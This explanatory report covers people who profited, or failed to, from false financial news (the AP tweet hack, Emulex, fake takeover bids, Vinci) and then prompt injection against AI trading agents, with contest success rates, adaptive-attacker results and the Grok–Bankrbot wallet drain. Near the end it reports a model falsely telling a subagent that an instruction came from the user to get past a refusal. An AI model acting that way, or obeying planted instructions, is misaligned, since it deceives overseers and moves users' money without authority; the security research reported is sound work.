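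Oli Freeling-Wilkinson, whose London company Knowsis helped trading firms use social media, told Rogow that these firms could not treat Twitter "like a news source". That is sound advice about Twitter in general, but this tweet came from the account of an established news agency, so a program that accepted only reports from reputable publishers would still have accepted it.

### The Syrian Electronic Army

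A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility on Twitter the same day. It supported Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, and had reportedly hijacked several Twitter accounts belonging to CBS News programmes the week before, according to WTKR.

US prosecutors first charged two suspected members of the Syrian Electronic Army, Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar, in 2014, but the charges stayed secret until March 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* lists conspiracy to carry out a hoax about a terrorist attack among the charges. The FBI offered $100,000 for information leading to the two men's arrest and believed both were in Syria.

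On 17 May 2018 a grand jury indicted Agha and Dardar on 11 counts. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the indictment came before a five-year time limit ran out on some of the alleged crimes, and that both men were still at large. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Indictment USA v. Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar* (2018) includes the AP tweet among many intrusions at news organisations, companies and government bodies. It charges the men with conspiracy to commit computer fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and nine counts of aggravated identity theft, none of which concerns an AP employee. No court has tested these allegations at trial, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Members of Syrian Electronic Army Indicted for Conspiracy* notes that the law presumes both men innocent.

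A third Syrian, Peter Romar, pleaded guilty to related crimes, but not to involvement in the tweet. The case against him and Dardar concerned extortion. *Criminal Complaint* (DiMauro, 2015), an FBI agent's sworn statement, describes how Dardar broke into companies' computers and demanded payment, while Romar received money in Germany that sanctions prevented victims from sending to Syria. The FBI identified about 14 victims, from whom Dardar had demanded more than $500,000 in total.

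Romar admitted conspiring to receive extortion proceeds and to unlawfully access computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Syrian Electronic Army Hacker Pleads Guilty*. A court later sentenced him to time already served. According to DiMauro's statement, Dardar added Romar as a Facebook friend on 29 April 2013, six days after the tweet. The statement does not tie Romar to the AP hack.

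Prosecutors say the hackers aimed to spread propaganda for Assad and retaliate against his critics. None of the 2018 indictment, DiMauro's statement, or the Justice Department's announcements alleges that the hackers traded on the tweet or shared in anyone else's trading profits. The indictment uses the phrase "private financial gain" only where prosecutors quote the wording of a computer-crime law.

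The lack of an allegation is some evidence, though not proof, that no hacker traded, because investigators were looking for money. The SEC and the CFTC planned to examine the biggest winners from the crash, according to Media Confidential's *AP Hacking* (2013), which summarised a New York Post report. The FBI later searched Dardar's email accounts and found evidence of extortion. DiMauro dates the earliest extortion to July 2013, months after the tweet, and Dardar's turn towards personal profit to late 2013. On the public evidence, the tweet was a political stunt, and any profits went to traders who had nothing to do with it.

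### What changed afterwards

AP disabled its other Twitter accounts after the attack and worked with Twitter to investigate it, MPR News reported.

Twitter made a more lasting change a month later, on 22 May, when it introduced login verification. This required a six-digit code sent to the owner's phone as well as the password, according to the company's announcement in Scoop's *Twitter announces two-factor authentication*. Critics had wanted such a feature for a year and complained more loudly after the AP tweet, according to Carrier Management (2013). Login verification made accounts harder to hijack, but only if their owners turned it on, and it gave readers no new way to tell whether a tweet was genuine.

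Financial firms kept using tweets. On the day of the crash, Bloomberg said it was not reconsidering its decision to show them on its terminals, the Daily Maverick reported. Hunsader expected high-frequency traders to see the crash as an opportunity and develop their news-reading programs faster, which could make a later false tweet more damaging.

Regulators had limited powers over the people and companies involved. In *SEC Seen As Powerless In Wake Of AP Hack Crash*, experts told Stendahl (2013) that the SEC had few tools to prevent a repeat. Chilton suggested that the CFTC could require trading firms to strengthen their cybersecurity and penalise those whose weak defences let hackers in. That might have stopped someone from hijacking a trading firm's account, but not the AP hack, because news organisations fall outside the CFTC's authority, as HuffPost's *AP Twitter Debacle Shows Why Companies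 Should Be Fined* pointed out. The Associated Press (2013) reported that a week after the tweet, the CFTC, the SEC and the FBI were investigating, but the CFTC's commissioners had outlined no immediate action.

The CFTC could act on the trading programs themselves. Gensler, its chairman, wanted to publish a consultation on risk controls for automated trading within two months. The CFTC had been preparing it long before the tweet, but the crash added urgency. *Opening Statement of Commissioner Scott D. O'Malia* (O'Malia, 2013) confirmed that the consultation was out by 12 September. It contained 124 questions and raised the possibility of legally defining high-frequency trading, an idea the agency then seemed likely to drop, according to The Trade's *CFTC will not target HFT in automated trading rules*. The CFTC later proposed Regulation Automated Trading, and A-Team Insight's *CFTC Technology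 Advisory Committee Takes Tough Stance on Automated Trading Regulation* reports its advisers' discussion of the rule.

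## Who has made money from false reports

The hackers who posted the false White House tweet in 2013 apparently made no money from it. Other people have published false reports to make money. In US court and regulatory records, their gains range from nothing to about $241,000, even in cases where the share price fell by more than half or more than doubled.

### The Emulex press release

Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old college student, was losing money on a trade when he invented a news story. In August 2000 he sold short 3,000 shares in Emulex, a Californian technology company, at an average of $80 each, according to the SEC (2000). A week later the price had passed $113, and he faced a loss of more than $97,000.

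Jakob had recently worked for Internet Wire, which distributes press releases. On 25 August, Internet Wire issued a release that he had sent in Emulex's name. It falsely claimed that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounts, that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its latest profit as a loss. A news service put the claims in a headline at 10:13 a.m., 43 minutes after the release, and Emulex's share price fell from $103.94 to $43 in the next 16 minutes. Nasdaq halted trading after Emulex told it the release was false. The shares closed at $105.75 (SEC, *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced*, 2001).

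While the price was falling, Jakob bought the shares he owed, which turned his loss into a profit of more than $54,000. Minutes later he bought another 3,500 shares, which he sold three days later for a profit of more than $186,000. Over three quarters of his gain came from the recovery. He knew the report was false when he bought, while anyone else buying at those prices was guessing.

Authorities estimated that investors lost about $50 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Accused in Emulex Hoax Is Released on Bail*. That is about 200 times what Jakob made. Most of the difference presumably went to buyers who had nothing to do with the hoax.

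### Two crashes for $97

James Craig, a trader in Scotland, caused two sharp falls in share prices and earned almost nothing from them. The SEC (2015) alleges that in January 2013 he set up Twitter accounts imitating two investment research firms, Muddy Waters and Citron Research.

On 29 January the fake Muddy Waters account claimed that the Justice Department was investigating Audience, a technology company. Trading didn't pick up until 2:19 p.m., more than two and a half hours after the first tweet. The shares then fell 28%, from $12.35 to $8.87, and Nasdaq halted trading at 2:22. The real Muddy Waters called the tweets a hoax at 2:30, and by 2:38 the price was back to $12.28.

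The next day the fake Citron account claimed that the US drug regulator had seized trial papers from Sarepta, a drug company. This time Sarepta's share price began to fall within about three minutes. It dropped 16%, from $29.30 to $24.50, but had recovered to $28.32 five minutes after the fall began.

Craig bought $3,549 of Audience shares and $19,537 of Sarepta shares, each time about ten minutes after the price had started to fall. He missed the lowest prices, making about $9 on the first purchase and $88 on the second. Investors who sold during the two falls lost an estimated $1.5 million.

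Even if Craig had timed his trades perfectly, buying at the lowest prices and selling at $12.28 and $28.32, he would have made only about $4,400 on the same money. In July he tried again with false tweets about Intuitive Surgical, a surgical robot company, but the market did not react and he did not trade.

Craig had argued on Twitter, under another name, that the culprit would be hard to find and would be liable for fraud only if they had profited. The SEC (2015) described his attempt to profit as "largely unsuccessful" but still charged him. Prosecutors filed criminal charges on the same day.

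### Takeover bids that nobody meant to make

A tender offer is a public offer to buy a company's shares, usually for more than the market price. Traders who believe an offer will pay almost as much as the bidder has promised, so a false offer can push up the share price. Two false offers appeared on EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings.

The first offer, filed on 14 May 2015, was for the cosmetics company Avon, in the name of a fictitious bidder, PTG Capital Partners. Avon's shares rose 20%. The SEC (2015) traced the filing to Sofia and accused Nedko Nedev, a Bulgarian trader who controlled an account with a large holding of Avon contracts for difference. These contracts pay the change in a share's price to someone who doesn't own the share. Nedev's had been losing value for months, and he sold almost half of them at the inflated price, for an extra profit of about $5,000.

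The SEC connected the same group to two earlier false reports. A 2014 press release about the insurer Tower Group earned two accounts more than $20,000 between them. A fake 2012 bid for Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory didn't raise the share price enough for Nedev to take a profit, The Peninsula reported.

Some people joked that the Avon bid could have fooled only computers and high-speed trading systems, according to Fortune (2015). Programs may well have bought some of the shares, but the joke isn't evidence that they did. The SEC's case was about who had sold shares.

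In November 2016 Robert Murray, a 24-year-old from Virginia, used EDGAR to publish a false bid of $12.50 a share for Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers. Fitbit's shares rose from about $8.55 at the previous day's close to about $9.27, according to the Justice Department's *Virginia Man Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court*. That was less than a fifth of the way to $12.50, so most of the market evidently doubted the bid. The rise still added $122 million to Fitbit's market value, according to Fortune (2017).

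Murray spent less than $1,000 on call options, which give their owner the right to buy shares at a fixed price until a set date. The SEC (2019) alleged that he made about $3,100 and that an accomplice, Mark Burns, made about $13,000.

Jonathan Larmore, who ran a property investment company, risked much more. In 2023 he spent over $775,000 on shares and short-dated call options in WeWork, an office-rental company on the verge of bankruptcy. He then announced that a firm he had created would buy WeWork shares at more than eight times their market price. The share price started jumping about a minute later, first by more than 70% and eventually by more than 150%, according to the Justice Department's *Former Real Estate CEO Sentenced To Five Years In Prison*.

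Larmore missed the expiry of most of his options by about an hour, according to Insurance Journal's *Fake WeWork Takeover Bid by Strip Mall Investor Gets Him Five Years* (2025). The judge noted that he had made no money but had stood to make about $40 million.

Larmore's defence lawyers said that 100 investors, almost all of them sophisticated, made about 87% of the WeWork trades while the announcement was circulating. If that is right, ordinary investors did little of the trading. But the figure doesn't separate professionals who read the announcement from programs that did.

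### A fee for opening the door

On 9 January 2024, someone who had taken control of the SEC's account on X posted that the SEC had approved exchange-traded funds for bitcoin, a decision investors had been waiting for. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC regained control of the account and disowned the post.

Eric Council, a 26-year-old from Alabama, had taken over the phone number linked to the account. His accomplices used the number to get into the account and publish the post, and they paid him in bitcoin, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months*. Council admitted to receiving about $50,000, according to the department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*.

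This was more than Nedev, Murray and Burns made combined, and it did not depend on the price of bitcoin. Prosecutors say the group wanted to manipulate that price, but they give no figure for trading profits. The case therefore shows that someone was willing to pay for a false report, but not that the buyer made the money back.

### Capital, access and timing

A trader's profit from a change in price is:

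profit = n × (selling price − buying price) − costs

Here n is the number of shares. A false report can change the prices but not n. Someone who publishes a false report without holding any shares, options or short position makes no money from the market, however far prices move.

The gains were tiny compared with the changes in market value. Emulex lost $2.2 billion in market value, and Jakob made about 1/9,000 of that. Murray and Burns together made about 1/7,600 of the rise in Fitbit's market value.

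A large position takes capital. Options reduce the amount needed, and Murray used them to make three times his stake, but the same return on a small stake is still a small sum. Even with enough capital, position size is limited because a large trader's own orders move the price, as the Larkmoor agent's did.

Market access requires a brokerage account, and the broker knows the customer's name and records every order. Timing was the most common cause of failure. Craig could not predict whether the market would react in three minutes, in two and a half hours or not at all, and he could not control when the real research firm would deny the story. Larmore had the capital and the account, but he lost his profit because of a delay of about an hour.

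Meeting the same three requirements also leaves evidence. Anyone who plans to profit from the first price movement has to take a position before the false report appears, and records show when they did. Burns bought his options minutes before the false Fitbit filing, which is hard to explain innocently. In the Avon case, the SEC compared trades in the suspect accounts with false announcements about three companies. The Peninsula reported that the SEC didn't tie Nedev directly to the announcements but argued that coincidence was "highly unlikely". A court froze about $2 million within three weeks of the Avon filing. Investigators also found Murray, even though he had studied earlier SEC cases and tried to hide his identity.

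Courts have usually taken back more than the hoaxers made. Jakob had to give up his gains and also pay the $97,000 he had avoided losing, and the SEC (2001) said the money would go to investors he had defrauded. The table lists this with the other outcomes, including the judgments over Avon that the SEC (2020) announced and the prison term in the SEC's *Robert W. Murray* (2018).

| Case | Gain | Money and other orders | Prison |
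|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex: Jakob | about $241,000 | about $353,000 repaid with interest; $102,642 penalty | 44 months |
| Avon and Tower Group: Nedev and two firms | about $25,000 | about $31,270 repaid with interest; $1.47 million in penalties | none in the civil case |
| Fitbit: Murray | about $3,100 | forfeiture of the proceeds | 2 years |
| Fitbit: Burns | about $13,000 | $13,886 repaid with interest; $60,000 penalty | none in the civil case |
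| WeWork: Larmore | nothing | 500 hours of community service | 5 years |
| SEC account: Council | about $50,000 | $50,000 forfeited | 14 months |

The man who made no money received the longest sentence. The court fined Nedev $470,000 by default, which generally means the defendant did not answer the case, and such a judgment can be hard to collect from someone abroad. US prosecutors also indicted Nedev, according to the SEC.

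Court records include only people whom investigators caught, and those people may have been unusually clumsy. Larmore's lawyers called him "a rank amateur". Anyone who made a large profit and escaped notice would be missing from the table, so it can't show how often false reports pay or how much the most successful fabricators earn. It does show that people who cause sharp price movements with false reports often make very little from them.

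### Articles for sale

Some false reports work over months rather than minutes. *Fake News: Evidence from Financial Markets* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2018) studied articles that companies had secretly paid writers to publish in praise of their shares. Rick Pearson, a regular contributor to the investment website Seeking Alpha, had investigated the practice undercover and given the articles to the SEC. His investigation gave the researchers 171 false articles by 20 authors about 47 companies, which they could compare with articles the same authors had apparently written without such payment.

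Because 171 articles is a small sample, the researchers also collected about 351,000 articles on more than 7,700 companies from Seeking Alpha and a similar site, Motley Fool. Software scored each article's language for signs of deception, and the researchers used the known false articles to calibrate it. They preferred to miss some false articles rather than accuse genuine ones, and classified 2.8% as false. These are weaker evidence than the first sample because nobody had separately established that they were false.

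The effect depended on company size. In the SEC's sample, false articles raised the share prices of small companies, but the entire gain disappeared over the following year. Medium-sized companies' shares fell and stayed down, perhaps because investors recognised the promotion and punished the company for it. In the larger set, false articles about large companies did not move prices. The researchers attribute this to reliable information being harder to obtain about small companies, which leaves fewer traders able to correct the price.

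At small companies, insiders had also positioned themselves to gain from the price movement, and the companies had issued more press releases and regulatory filings around the time of the articles. Prices moved further when insiders also traded. The researchers found no unusual insider trading at large companies. This statistical pattern is not proof against any particular person, but it fits the figures in the court cases. Insiders often own many shares already, and a price rise that takes months to fade gives them far more time to trade than Craig had.

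The articles also damaged trust in genuine news. After the SEC's investigation became public, articles on these sites prompted less trading, even when they were legitimate. The drop was larger for articles that the software rated as less authentic. Readers used the words "fake" and "fraud" more often in comments, but their use had no relation to whether an article was actually false. Readers had become more suspicious but no better at identifying false articles, so they wrongly doubted more genuine ones. None of the court figures include this harm.

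A false report can also depress a price for longer than an account hijacking lasts. In 2018 an article falsely claimed that Farmland Partners, a property company, had fabricated most of its earnings, and the shares fell by more than 40% in a day. The people behind the article had sold the shares short beforehand, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets*, which describes research by Austin Moss and Betty Liu. Moss adds that some people write false financial news to earn money from clicks, and others do it out of ideology or because they enjoy fooling investors. Earning money from clicks requires no trade, so brokers' records would not reveal it.

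### The Vinci hoax

Nobody has publicly established who wrote the false report about Vinci, a large French construction company, or whether they profited. At 4:05 p.m. on 22 November 2016, Bloomberg's Paris office received an email that looked like a Vinci press release. It said the company had found accounting irregularities, would report losses and had dismissed its chief financial officer. Bloomberg sent its first headline to clients 64 seconds later, and Vinci's shares fell 18.28%.

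Bloomberg began to withdraw and correct its reports at 4:14, and the price recovered much of the loss. Investors who had sold after the headlines lost €6.5 million, according to *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (France's Court of Cassation, 2024).

According to the court, Bloomberg's journalists checked little. They looked at the date and place on the release and formed a general impression that it came from a company they knew. They did not read all 590 words or see the address it was sent from. The release used English legal phrases, although Vinci wrote to Bloomberg only in French, and they could have checked Vinci's website, where the release did not appear. Bloomberg required its journalists to verify press releases and had software to warn them about unknown senders.

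France's market regulator, the AMF, fined Bloomberg €5 million in 2019. An appeal court reduced the fine to €3 million because of the quick corrections, and the Court of Cassation upheld the lower amount in February 2024. No one accused Bloomberg of profiting or intending to mislead, but European Union law also treats spreading false information as market manipulation when the person should have known it was false. Journalists who follow the rules of their profession have a defence, but the court found that Bloomberg's journalists had not followed them.

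This moves some of the cost of a false report to the organisation that passes it on. It also creates a conflict between speed and accuracy for any publisher whose customers pay to receive headlines within seconds. Bloomberg argued that its journalists had acted in good faith and were victims of a sophisticated hoax. Several journalists' organisations supported its appeal.

The day after the hoax, the AMF announced in *The consequences of the serious market dysfunction relative to the Vinci share* (2016) that it would need to find out who might have taken advantage of the fall. Global Construction Review reported that, after the 2021 appeal ruling, Bloomberg said the culprit had still not been found. Vinci described a later false release that contained an anonymous "pseudo-claim" of responsibility. These facts are consistent with either a political stunt or a successful fraud.

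### The tariff headline

On 7 April 2025 a false headline added trillions of dollars to the value of US shares for a few minutes. There is no evidence that anyone planned it. Share prices had been falling since President Donald Trump announced tariffs on 2 April. At about 8:30 a.m. a television host asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause on the tariffs. Hassett replied only that the president would decide.

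Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, reconstructed what followed:

| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb |
| 10:11 | An X account with nearly 700 followers posts that Trump is considering a pause for every country except China |
| 10:13 | An account with 850,000 followers repeats it |
| About 10:14 | Presenters on the business channel CNBC mention the claim to explain the rally |
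| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House has called the story "fake news" |

Prices rose two minutes before the first known post, so that post can't have started the rally. The account's owner later said that trading desks had begun sending out the headline at 10:09. Nobody has identified the headline's source, but it may have been a careless summary of Hassett's answer.

The larger account's owner told The Wall Street Journal that the headline had seemed credible "given the market movement". The owner took a rising price as evidence that the headline was true and passed it on to 850,000 people. The program in the Larkmoor example made the same mistake when it took a falling price as a sign that something was wrong at the factory.

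Reuters then published the claim based on CNBC's report. A machine reader that looked for a second source would have found two respected news organisations, but neither had independent evidence. Reuters later withdrew its story, and CNBC corrected its own within about 20 minutes.

Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause on some tariffs for every country except China. But the headline was false on 7 April, when the White House denied that anyone was considering such a pause. A program that judged reports only by whether they matched later events might still have marked it correct.

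### Bets that a published source settles

In all these cases, the author's profit depended on how other traders reacted. A prediction market can remove that dependence. Its contracts pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and their rules often name the published source used to determine whether it did.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a trade website lists Larkmoor's factory as closed on 1 March, and costs 5 cents because hardly anyone expects it to. Somebody who buys 10,000 contracts for $500 would receive $10,000 if it did. A false entry would trigger the payment, even if every trader knew the factory was open. Larkmoor's share price would not have to move, and a correction on 2 March might come too late to reverse the payment.

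In November 2025, someone may have made money by falsifying a map of the war in Ukraine. The technology publication 404 Media reported that someone had edited the Institute for the Study of War's widely used map to show a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad that had not happened. The prediction market Polymarket was using the map to settle bets on whether Russia would capture the town. The false advance disappeared after the bets had been settled. The institute confirmed that the edit was unauthorised but did not say that betting was the reason for it.

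The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish who made the edit or whether that person held any contracts. When a single source settles the contracts, an investigator should look for different evidence. A false report about a company moves its share price, but a false entry in a settlement source may cause no unusual price movement, leaving only a list of who collected.

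## Prompt injection against AI agents

In every case so far, a false report made money for its author only if other people or programs traded on it, or if it settled a bet. Prompt injection can work without either, because an agent that controls a brokerage account or a cryptocurrency wallet may obey a planted instruction to send money straight to the attacker. The planted text doesn't need to describe any event.

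### One stream of text

Like the recruiter's software that read a CV with a hidden instruction, the Larkmoor agent's model receives the owner's instructions and the posts it reads as one run of text. Software can label the posts as outside material, but the label is only more text. Training makes the model more likely to follow the label but does not guarantee that it will.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a weakness in older software that engineers learned to fix. An attacker types a database command into a form that expects something like a name, and a badly written website runs the command. Developers prevent this by writing the command in advance with a slot for the name, so that the database treats anything in the slot as a name. David C argues that prompt injection may never have such a complete remedy, because a language model has no equivalent of the slot. SQL injection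 attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built many websites without protection, and the same could happen with AI agents.

David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special permissions that an outsider can trick into using them on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage they can do. If a business can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

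The hidden line in the CV was an indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model itself, for example in a broker's customer chat. Indirect injection is the main concern for a trading agent because it takes instructions from its owner but reads posts by strangers.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising the distinction between direct and indirect injection. Security researchers have since demonstrated indirect injection many times in products people were using.

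### Public contests

Much of the evidence on how often injection succeeds comes from contests that pay outsiders to attack AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate their policies. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Indirect attacks succeeded much more often than direct ones; for attempts to extract confidential information, the rates were 29.8% and 7.8%. On a selected set of attacks, one try produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten tries produced nearly all of them for most models.

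Dziemian and colleagues ran a later contest, limited to indirect injection, with the security company Gray Swan, several AI developers and the British and US governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking a user's email, and let the participant control one piece of text the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it made the agent take a specified harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

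Participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at times, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 4.82% for agents that used software tools, 3.13% for agents that operated a computer screen and 2.51% for coding agents. A trading agent belongs in the first group because it places orders by calling a broker's software.

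These rates understate how often the agents took the harmful action, because they count only attempts in which the agent's reply also concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment criteria in about 53% of those, which gives the published 8.5%. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 took the action in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. Concealment matters if the user can still undo the action, but an honest report is much less useful once an agent has sold shares or sent money.

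Attacks were also easier in the contest than they would be outside it because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Someone who posts false news about Larkmoor normally sees neither the owner's instructions nor the agent's list of tools. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that have one turn to work. They also warn that even a low rate can cause real harm when an agent processes thousands of outside texts a day.

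The number of successful attacks against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Participants did not run out of working attacks, even against the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

An attack that works on one model often works on others. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This adds to Wang and Saxena's concern about agents that rely on the same few models, because switching models may not protect an owner either.

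Gray Swan has kept the contest going. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, as well as a three-week bounty for attacks on complete agent products. Testing complete products matters because a test of the model alone would miss any protections a company adds around it.

### Success rates in late 2026

AI developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, covers the same types of agent. Gray Swan selected from its contests 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models, and measured how often an attacker would succeed within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

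| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but the comparison comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers but without its protections against prompt injection. Anthropic understood that Gray Swan had tested rival models through their public services, which may have had extra protections.

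In tool use, the setting closest to a trading agent, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.0% even after 15 attempts. Most of its failures occurred when it was operating a computer screen. The tool-use result is encouraging for brokers' customers because nearly all the broker agents in Finance Magnates' count ran on Claude, although customers may be using other versions.

The figures also show why a single-attempt rate can mislead. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

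P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For Fable 5, with p = 0.6%, the formula predicts 8.6% at 15 attempts, somewhat more than the measured 6.5%, probably because attempts are not fully independent. When one attack fails in a scenario, the next tends to fail too. As a rough guide, if each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success and attempts were independent, an agent that read 1,000 hostile texts would have a 63% chance of obeying at least one.

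Repeated attempts also give a defender more chances to notice the attacker. David C recommends logging an agent's inputs, outputs and tool use, because attackers usually have to refine their text, and their early failures may appear in the log as failed requests to other software.

Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its results, because a fixed set of old attacks can't show how a model would fare against an attacker who adapts. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer models. The table shows the results for the stronger of two versions of Shade against models with extended reasoning on. "Probes" are detectors that check incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

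| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

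With the probes on, the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 fell by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell only from 38 to 36. The probes would therefore help far more against an attacker who gets one attempt than against one who gets 200.

Anthropic reasonably regards this test as much more generous to the attacker than real conditions, since Shade had been trained on the same scenarios and few real attackers could make 200 attempts unnoticed. The results concern coding, so they don't establish a success rate for attacks on trading agents. They do show that a model can have an attack success rate of 0.1% against known attacks and more than 50% against an attacker trained for the task.

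Some of Fable 5.1's weakness came from another safety measure, classifiers that can pass a request to an older model if they flag it as possibly involving cyberattacks or dangerous biology. In the stronger Shade test, they passed about 64% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came from those requests, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the diverted requests, since they may have been the most dangerous ones.

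Attacks succeeded much less often in other settings. When the agent operated a computer screen, a version of Shade trained for that setting succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1. In a web browser, attacks that testers developed against an older Claude model succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards. None succeeded with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second classifier that can block the agent's actions.

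Newer models are not always more resistant. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outside researchers found Mythos 5 and its safeguards less effective at blocking prompt injection. They criticised Anthropic for placing this and other declines in safety under a reassuring headline, and found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 in most of the later tests, but with the probes off, Sonnet 5 did better than both against Shade in coding. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November.

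### The Grok and Bankrbot transfer

In May 2026, an attacker used public text from one AI program to make another send money. The first was Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to people on X. The second was Bankr's Bankrbot, which carries out cryptocurrency transactions that users request in posts. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that the attacker got the two programs to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, out of a wallet linked to Grok.

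Bankr had created the wallet automatically. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said nobody at xAI administered it and Grok's X account controlled it entirely, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. A post from that account could therefore carry the owner's authority even when a stranger had supplied its content. According to the explanation reported in CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok replied publicly to the attacker and Bankrbot acted on the reply as an order. CryptoSlate could not examine the attacker's original post because it had been deleted.

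If that account is right, the failure lay mostly in how the programs were connected. Grok may have only answered a stranger, which is its normal function. Bankrbot then treated the answer as a decision by the account holder. Checking the sender would not have helped, because the reply came from Grok's real account. The AP tweet of 2013 also came from a genuine account, but hackers had to steal a password to post it.

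Accounts differ on how much of the money was returned. Bankr said that about 80% had been returned and the remaining 20% was in dispute, according to BeInCrypto. An article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC says that all of the money was returned, after conversion into other currencies. Bankr's figure deserves more weight because Bankr ran the wallet and had little reason to overstate its own unresolved losses. On a loss of $150,000, the disputed part would be about $30,000.

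Even that amount is nearly twice what Murray and Burns made together from the false Fitbit bid. The attacker did not need to take a position beforehand or time a trade to other people's reactions, but still needed a market to turn the tokens into money. MEXC reports that the recipient quickly sold them all and that the token, which trades in very small volumes, crashed before recovering. The $150,000 to $200,000 figure therefore values the tokens at market prices and may differ from what the attacker received.

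OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) describes an earlier incident involving the two programs, in which Grok created a wallet and issued 17 tokens through Bankrbot in March 2025. One token reached a market value of $30 million. In response, Bankrbot's developers blocked Grok from using the service. By May 2026 Bankrbot was evidently acting on Grok's posts again, so the block had either ended or stopped working.

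The OECD marks both of its summaries as AI-generated. The second describes Grok as having deliberately exploited a loophole, but the events it lists don't require intent. A chatbot could issue tokens without planning to if it answered public requests and a connected program acted on its answers.

Anthropic's system card describes a related problem with no outside attacker. A subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) refused to post a code review because a message from another agent did not prove that the user had agreed. Fable 5.1 then started a second subagent and falsely told it that the instruction came from the user. Auto mode blocked the command. The first subagent was right to refuse, but a program can't reliably determine who is behind a message from the message alone.

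### Defences and their costs

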